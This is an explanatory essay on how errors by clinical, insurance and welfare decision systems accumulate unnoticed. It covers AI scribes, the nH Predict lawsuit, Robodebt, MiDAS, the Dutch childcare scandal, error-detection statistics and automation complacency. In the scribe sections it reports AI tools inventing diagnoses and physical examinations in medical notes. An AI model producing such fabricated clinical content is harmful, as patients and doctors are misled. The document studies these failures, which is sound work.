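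Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The test by Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and a false alarm would then count as a correct prediction. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals adopted the new model. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care.

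### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can harm patients and become more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre treats only patients who a model predicts will live at least six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from patients who would benefit, and their earlier deaths match the model's predictions.

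In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's accuracy, measured by AUC, is 0.60. When the centre follows the model and stops treating the fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71, because fast-growing tumours now lead to death more often, as the model predicted.

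van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before. They proved that some models are both. Their proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now use the model to treat one of two groups. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. A change in AUC then has these meanings:

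| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

Sepsis alerts resemble the case in the top row. If an alert leads to effective treatment, the model's AUC should fall, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC could switch off a model that is saving lives.

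Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the bad outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. If the old predictions still match the outcomes, using the model has not changed those outcomes.

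The researchers also simulated a range of ordinary treatment effects and found that some of the resulting models were harmful and self-fulfilling. They did not document a hospital where this had happened, and real treatment policies are more complicated than the simulated ones. Still, their result suggests that monitoring a model's accuracy is not enough, and that a hospital also needs to know whether patients do better than they would have without the model.

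### AI tools that write clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft a note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for two months in 2024. They checked 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

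Missing information was the most common problem, affecting 18% of the drafts. Another 11.5% contained made-up information, and 9.3% contained something included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. Most errors were minor, but 5.3% of the drafts contained one that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. In one case, the scribe wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

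UC Davis handles about 1.9 million patient encounters a year. If a scribe drafted a note for each one with the same error rate, the calculation would be

1,900,000 × 5.3% ≈ 101,000 drafts with a potentially serious error.

If doctors corrected 95% of these errors, about 5,000 notes a year would still enter the records with an error, or about 1,000 if they corrected 99%. The error rate comes from only 19 faulty drafts, so the yearly number of faulty notes before correction could reasonably be anywhere from 65,000 to 155,000. The scribes also date from 2024, and not every encounter needs this kind of note.

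There is little evidence on how many errors doctors catch. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. These figures don't measure how many errors they caught, because some of the untouched drafts were presumably correct, and a doctor might rewrite half a note for style and still overlook a wrong dose. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, which suggests that their standards of review differ a great deal.

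*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter count. The study ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 test consultations, and AI models flagged 5,898 possible errors that seemed important in the 565 resulting notes. Two other AI reviewers tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The figure fell to 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented.

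Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a cardiology clinic where *pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, became the Dutch word for "plant care". A false examination is more dangerous than a garbled word because a doctor would probably notice the wrong word, but might not notice a plausible finding that nobody had made.

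An AI scribe's measured error rate depends heavily on the standard used to count errors. When Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital told that its scribe has a 5% error rate therefore learns little unless it also knows what counted as an error.

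Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by one scribe company in which 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits contained invented information. In another comparison they cite, 30 reviewers rated notes from 11 AI scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality. These results suggest that human notes are still better, but scribes have benefits that these comparisons did not measure. Doctors at the cardiology clinic spent about 30% less time on documentation and could look at their patients instead of a keyboard.

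AI scribes can also pass on other people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12. Once a doctor signs such a note, the next doctor may rely on it, and a prediction model may use its diagnoses as input. No one seems to have measured how far such errors spread.

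### What hospitals and regulators can see

Many hospitals do not test prediction models on their own patients. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked it for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single test, so these figures probably overstate how many would notice a model becoming less accurate over time.

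The incidents reported to regulators are mostly ones that someone can date and describe. In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Doctors and patients can also submit reports. Regulators can use these reports to spot a fault that has occurred at several hospitals, but they cannot calculate an error rate from them, because many incidents go unreported and nobody records how often people use the devices without trouble.

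In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined MAUDE reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Much hospital software, including most tools that only draft notes, also falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Even if the rules had covered the biased score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it would have been hard to report, because no single patient could have known that a healthier person with the same score had received help.

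### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how much more a hospital system can learn by planning the comparison in advance. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. A commercial system scored the AI group's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

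The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But extra detections alone do not prove a benefit, because some small cancers might never have caused harm.

The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and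 it succeeded, because the upper end of the likely range was 18% higher.

Screening with AI also found 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, and produced no more false alarms. These results are much stronger evidence than an AUC, because the randomized control group shows what would have happened without AI. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered within about two years, so the researchers could eventually learn which patients had cancer. But one round of screening cannot show whether radiologists would lose some of their skill after years of reading mammograms with AI, or whether the system would stay as accurate when clinics replace their X-ray machines.

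## Automated refusals of insurance claims and public benefits

When an insurer or a benefits office wrongly refuses to pay, the error may stand unless the person complains, whereas a patient whose sepsis is missed by hospital software gets sicker, which gives a doctor another chance to notice. A rule or a statistical model makes or strongly influences the payment decision, and the person refused has to find the error and prove it. That person is often old, ill or out of work, and may not know that software played any part. The organisation saves money on each wrong refusal, so the problem will not show up in its accounts, as it eventually would if a customer service agent paid too many refunds.

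### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible use Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. These insurers usually require prior authorization for expensive care, meaning they must approve it before they will pay for it. Post-acute care, which helps people recover after a hospital stay, is an obvious place for insurers to save money. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

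UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which developed a model called nH Predict. The model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will need care. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over the model. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

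The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors, that managers disciplined employees who departed from the predictions, and that staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. One allegation has some independent support, since according to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

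UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said that the tool only helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers hoped to achieve and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw it, but not the source code or the data. The order does not decide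 whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected patients, and said she expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

A verdict might still not reveal the model's error rate. If UnitedHealth promised that doctors would decide claims and then let software decide them, it broke its contracts even if every refusal was medically correct.

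### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate subcommittee's staff had better access than the public and obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, which together cover almost 60% of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold.

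Hardly anyone outside UnitedHealthcare could have noticed the rise in refusals of post-acute care. Insurers had to report only one refusal rate, covering all types of care, and UnitedHealthcare's rose from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. Post-acute care makes up a small share of all requests, so even a large change there barely affects the overall rate.

The documents do not prove that software caused the increase. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the others to staff. Reviews became faster and refusals more common. According to the company's minutes, refusals rose because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If that is true, some of the additional refusals were correct. At Humana, refusals for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions for human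 reviewers, and the investigators found no evidence of how far the company used automation to refuse requests. They concluded that the pattern was troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to reverse wrong refusals early. It could also approve requests from people likely to appeal and refuse the rest, which would improve its record on appeal even if it made just as many wrong refusals. The documents show only that the group explored the idea.

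The subcommittee's Democratic majority conducted the investigation, but concern about the refusals has since become bipartisan. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes how he and Senator Hawley wrote to the three insurers again in 2026. In their letter to Humana, the senators noted that the company's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities had risen from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024. All three companies had told the subcommittee that people make every final decision to refuse care.

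### Why appeals do not give an error rate

The complaint alleges that more than 90% of refusals are reversed when patients challenge them, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. News stories often report the first figure as nH Predict's error rate. Even if both figures are right, one can infer almost nothing from them about how often the refusals are wrong.

Suppose that an insurer refuses 100,000 requests. Patients appeal 200 of these refusals, win 180 appeals and lose 20. If the appeals give the right answer, 180 refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 99,800. If all of those were right, the error rate is 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it is 99.98%. When patients appeal a share a of refusals and win a share w of their appeals, the limits are

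lowest possible error rate = a × w

highest possible error rate = 1 − a × (1 − w).

The 0.2% is not even a figure for Medicare Advantage. The complaint took it from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers insurance that people buy for themselves on a government website. Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, has separate figures for skilled nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). More appeals raise the lower limit but leave most of the uncertainty:

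| Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals won | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

Even the lower limits may be too high, because a successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the doctor may have left out a document the first time.

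Appealed refusals are a biased sample, so their error rate can't be assumed to hold for the refusals nobody appealed. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a determined doctor or a relative with time to spare, so the refusals they challenge are probably wrong more often than the rest. The bias could also run the other way for some patients, since the sickest people may have the best claim to care but be least able to argue for it.

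Success on appeal is also a poor measure of nH Predict. HHS OIG found that patients won 97% of appeals against naviHealth's refusals of skilled nursing care, close to the 95% average across all 19 insurers in the review. HHS OIG did not examine nH Predict. Results also depend on the type of care. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36% of the refusals that patients appealed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

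Independent experts can show how often refusals are wrong by checking a random sample. HHS OIG did this for Medicare Advantage as a whole in a 2022 study. It randomly sampled 250 refusals issued by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. The investigators objected to 33 of 247 refusals, or 13%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022).

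Treating these as a simple random sample, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 247) ≈ 4 percentage points,

so the true rate was probably between 9% and 17%. KFF's data for 2019 show that patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals. On their own, those numbers would allow any error rate from 6% to about 99%. Checking some 250 files removed most of that uncertainty.

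The two sources together also suggest that the success rate of appeals greatly exaggerates how often insurers are wrong, and that about half of the wrong refusals in 2019 went unchallenged. Out of every 100 refusals that year, about 13 were wrong, and about six of those were overturned on appeal. The other seven were among the 92 or so refusals that nobody appealed, which gives an error rate of about 8% for that group, compared with more than 80% for the refusals that patients did appeal. These estimates are crude because some successful appeals relied on new paperwork and the sources cover different groups of insurers.

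AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the 2022 study was misleading, since insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If 13% of the refusals were wrong, insurers wrongly refused fewer than 1 request in 100. The objection is fair for the average patient, but HHS OIG estimated that the same error rate across all of 2019 would mean 84,812 wrong refusals.

No one seems to have published a random check of refusals involving nH Predict. UnitedHealth could probably arrange one in a few weeks, for a small fraction of the cost of the lawsuit.

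### AI in traditional Medicare

The US government is now testing a similar approach in traditional Medicare, where it pays hospitals and doctors directly and rarely requires prior authorization. KFF counted about two reviews per 100 people in 2024, compared with 170 per 100 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026, Medicare launched a trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implants that stimulate nerves.

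There is a reasonable case for such checks. An earlier programme that required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. WISeR also requires a clinician to confirm each refusal. Its weak point is that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. This treats prevented spending as a proxy for prevented waste, so a company can earn as much by blocking a treatment that a patient needs as by blocking a useless one.

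A low success rate on appeal would not show that WISeR's refusals are correct. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 95%. The trial covers only six states, so researchers can compare spending and patients' health there with the rest of the country. Medicare would still have to check a random sample of refusals to find out how many are wrong.

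### Three government scandals

There is firmer evidence from three government systems, because courts, auditors or official inquiries later established much of what went wrong.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | About 2005–2019 |
| Type of system | Fixed formula | Fixed rules | Strict legal rule, with a machine learning model to select cases from 2013 |
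| Scale | About 433,000 people | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Money returned | A$751 million in refunds, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | $21 million in refunds, plus a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

**Robodebt.** Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt, the popular name for its debt recovery scheme, instead took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly:

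assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26.

Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year without claiming benefits, then loses the job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The formula averages the earnings to $500 for every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the formula produces a false debt of $200 for each of those fortnights, or $2,600 in total.

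Centrelink wrote to people and asked them to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they could not, it treated the average as their actual income. The agency could process only about 20,000 such cases a year by hand, but with automation it processed about 20,000 a week.

The scheme's victims protested publicly within months through a campaign called #NotMyDebt, with help from journalists and legal aid lawyers. Some Centrelink employees also objected. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that the law did not allow debts based on averages. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had kept this problem from the cabinet.

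Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the government did not challenge them in a higher court, where the result would have been public. People who won their appeals escaped their debts, but the government kept sending letters to everyone else. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

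The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment benefits. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they did not match. If the claimant failed to reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the software issued a finding of fraud. In some cases it also spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, as Robodebt did. The worst flaw was that the rules treated a mismatch or an unanswered message as proof of intent to defraud. The state demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collected it from wages and tax refunds.

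Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. By the time the state took money from their wages, the deadline for an appeal had often passed. Complaints at first achieved little, partly because the agency had cut about a third of its staff and claimants struggled to get through by phone. The agency also had little reason to doubt the penalties, because they brought in money for it. Claimants' lawyers, including a group at the University of Michigan's law school, recognised the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings later that year.

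Michigan then reviewed the cases systematically, which no appeal could do. Of 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. (The often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) Of another 22,589 findings in which employees had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is about half the software's error rate but still very high.

**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** The Dutch tax authority paid parents most of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A mother who received €15,000 and could document only €1,400 of her €1,500 share might have to repay all €15,000.

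Officials applied this rule themselves, and it produced the ruinous debts, but software helped decide who faced it. From 2013, a machine learning model scored applications for risk and sent the high-scoring ones to an official, who got no explanation of the score. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority later judged discriminatory. Officials also cut off whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency.

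Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, began to challenge these decisions in 2014. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families, and the tax authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the authority had acted unlawfully. Senior officials set her memo aside, and parliament learned of it only years later. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

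### How far these cases apply to AI

Robodebt and MiDAS were simple automation that did not learn from data, so they are not evidence that machine learning models make more mistakes than people do. A competent clerk could have found Robodebt's flaw with simple arithmetic, and a model that could read payslips would very likely have made fewer mistakes than Robodebt's formula, which divided annual income by 26. The Dutch case did involve machine learning, but the model only selected people for scrutiny, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even without the model.

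The three cases are better evidence about institutions. Harm can clearly add up across tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions when an agency makes accusations with little effort and leaves the accused to disprove them, whatever kind of software it uses. The cases give much less support to the idea that nobody notices. Victims, their lawyers and some officials noticed early, but the people who could have stopped the systems ignored or buried their warnings.

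Machine learning could make such errors harder to prove. Robodebt's formula treated everyone the same way, so one court case was enough to discredit hundreds of thousands of debts. A model like nH Predict gives each patient a separate estimate based on many characteristics. If one family proves that a patient's estimate was too low, the insurer can argue, perhaps correctly, that the next patient is different.

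## Why slow failures go unnoticed

Robodebt's victims noticed its errors because each letter demanded money for a particular period, and anyone who still had their payslips could check the sum. Many slow failures can't be checked this way. Often the organisation never collects the data that would reveal the harm. Even when it does, people tend to stop looking closely at a system that is usually right.

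### Decisions nobody can check later

An organisation finds out whether it was right for only some of its decisions, and the decision itself often determines which ones. A bank, for instance, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

This can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a bank approves 8,000 loans a year and 400 of the borrowers default, a rate of 5%. A stricter model approves only 7,000 of the same applicants, of whom 280 default, a rate of 4%. The 1,000 extra refusals avoided 120 defaults but turned away 880 people who would have repaid. That might be sensible if defaults are expensive enough, but the bank can't work this out because it never learns that the 880 would have repaid. Appeals against insurance refusals have a similar gap, since they test only the refusals that someone contests.

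Some errors only become apparent long after they are made. If a flawed model grants 50 bad mortgages a month and borrowers take three years to default, the bank will have granted 1,800 bad mortgages before the first one fails. With credit card fraud, customers usually complain within weeks, so the same number of monthly errors would produce a backlog of perhaps 50 or 100.

Other errors are missing from the records that a checker reads. Even a perfect reader of case files cannot find income that nobody entered in them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to flag mistaken payments in SNAP, the US food aid programme. The number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors rose only from 17, when the AI missed more of the errors it could detect, to 21, when it caught all of them, because there were some types of error it could not detect.

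AI checkers have particular trouble noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of AI-written clinical notes and found that they were poor at detecting omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including new instructions and more votes per note, made them good enough to use. This weakness is serious because missing information was the most common fault in the notes that doctors checked at UC Davis.

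### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Even an office that can learn the right answer has to check a lot of cases to notice a small change. To compare the error rates of two periods, it needs roughly

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

checked cases in each period, where p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. With this many cases, the office has an 80% chance of noticing a real change of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. If nothing has changed, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 2 is there because chance affects the results of both periods.

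For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, p is 0.011 and d is 0.002, so

n = 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002² ≈ 43,500.

Larger changes need far fewer cases:

| Change in error rate | Checked cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,900 |
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 1.0% to 5.0% | 290 |

An office that checks 500 cases a month would notice a jump in the error rate from 1% to 5% within weeks. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%, it would need more than seven years of checks before the change and another seven after it. If the system makes a million decisions a month, the smaller rise would produce 2,000 extra errors every month during that time.

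The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.01 within each month, as in the earlier example of an office with 10,000 cases, the monthly error rate typically swings by about one percentage point, however many cases there are. A rise of 0.2 points is hidden by those swings even if staff check every case. By the same formula, with months in place of cases, the office would need about 435 months of data before the rise and another 435 after it to detect the change.

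These numbers are for a fairly simple method. An office that keeps a running total of errors can often notice a lasting rise sooner, but with any method, a small change looks much like bad luck.

### Averages that hide a small group

A small rise in the overall error rate can mean a much larger rise for a small group of people. Suppose the million monthly decisions include 20,000 about people with an unusual work history, and the error rate for this group rises from 1% to 11% while everyone else's stays at 1%. The overall rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, a change that takes 43,500 checked cases to notice. If the office checked only this group, about 90 cases in each period would be enough.

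But it would have to know which group to check. If it compared 100 groups, about five would seem to have changed by chance, and requiring stronger evidence for each would again increase the number of cases needed. Some people also belong to groups that nobody records.

An average of this kind concealed the rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care.

### Standards that slide

Many organisations compare each quarter's results with the previous quarter's. A benefits office, for example, might investigate if its error rate rises by more than 0.2 percentage points in a quarter. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 points every quarter, it will reach 3% after five years without triggering an investigation. If the office instead compared each quarter's rate with the original 1%, it would investigate in the third quarter.

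In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists assumes that the fish stocks at the start of its career were normal. Stocks can therefore shrink for a century while every generation sees only a modest decline.

AI systems probably make it easier for standards to decline, because companies replace the systems often. A company usually compares a new model with the one before it, and after a few replacements nobody may remember how well the original staff did the work. The way reviewers count errors can also change. The measured error rate of AI-written clinical notes depended heavily on how strict the reviewer was, so a worsening system can seem to improve if reviewers gradually become more lenient.

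Comparing error rates with a fixed standard can cause false alarms. If an office gives its software the easy cases first and harder ones later, the error rate should rise above the original 1% even if the software is no worse. The office can avoid this by running every new version on the same set of old cases with known answers, although those cases will gradually stop resembling current ones.

### Losses spread over many firms

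If 2,000 shops use the same ordering software and it costs each of them $5,000 a year in wasted stock, the total loss is $10 million a year. No single shop loses enough to justify paying for an investigation. The supplier has little reason to add up the losses and may not have access to the shops' accounts. Incident-reporting laws rarely help, because they mostly cover single serious events.

Surveys of companies are one substitute for a total. In October 2026, BSI, the British standards body, published the study *The cost of AI failure*. *Human by Design* (2026), a later BSI report from the same research, states that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the previous year and only 38% had an AI governance programme. The research also included a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*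 that 47% of the businesses BSI surveyed had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

Such figures are a poor measure of how much harm has built up. A company with one failure counts the same as a company with ten thousand, and a "failure" could be anything from a wrong answer to a data breach. BSI also sells audits and training in AI governance, so it benefits if companies worry about AI failures. More importantly, managers can report only the failures that someone noticed. If anything, the 75% suggests that companies commonly notice AI failures.

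Organisations that notice an AI incident do not always change how they govern AI. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy in response. Some of the others may have fixed the fault without needing a new policy.

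### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Researchers first studied it among pilots and other operators of automated equipment. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely too much on a system. They can follow a wrong recommendation, or they can fail to act because the system gave no warning. The absence of a warning is harder to check than a recommendation, because it doesn't direct a nurse to a particular patient.

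Some of this inattention is reasonable. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts of financial statements written by another AI. The researchers told the reviewer that looking up one line cost three minutes and that missing an error cost ten hours. Nine lookups were enough to check a whole draft, so checking everything paid only if the share of faulty drafts was above

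27 minutes / 600 minutes = 4.5%.

At an error rate of 1%, fully checking 10,000 drafts would take 4,500 hours and save only 1,000 hours. A company that skips the checks is acting sensibly, although the 1,000 hours of harm still add up. The calculation changes if the errors harm somebody else. An insurer that wrongly refuses nursing care isn't harmed in the way the patient is, so it will tend to check less than it should.

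People also miss errors because the errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "no".

People who label data for AI systems also miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this by varying how often these targets appeared. In one study, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the cases were targets. Asking several people to judge each case usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition. If each of nine people independently has a 55% chance of missing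 a target, the majority will miss it 62% of the time.

A more accurate system usually still lets fewer errors through, although complacency reduces the benefit. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, people checking 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 tools in the first condition and 30 of 100 in the second. The danger is greater when a system has been reliable for a long time and then slowly gets worse, because people still check it as if errors were rare.

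The errors in those experiments were not mistakes by AI. Several other studies tested how well people check AI advice or AI work directly:

- Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.
- *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.
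- In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose a manoeuvre with the help of an automated adviser. They followed its advice 75% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Explaining how the adviser worked made no significant difference to how often they followed the wrong advice.
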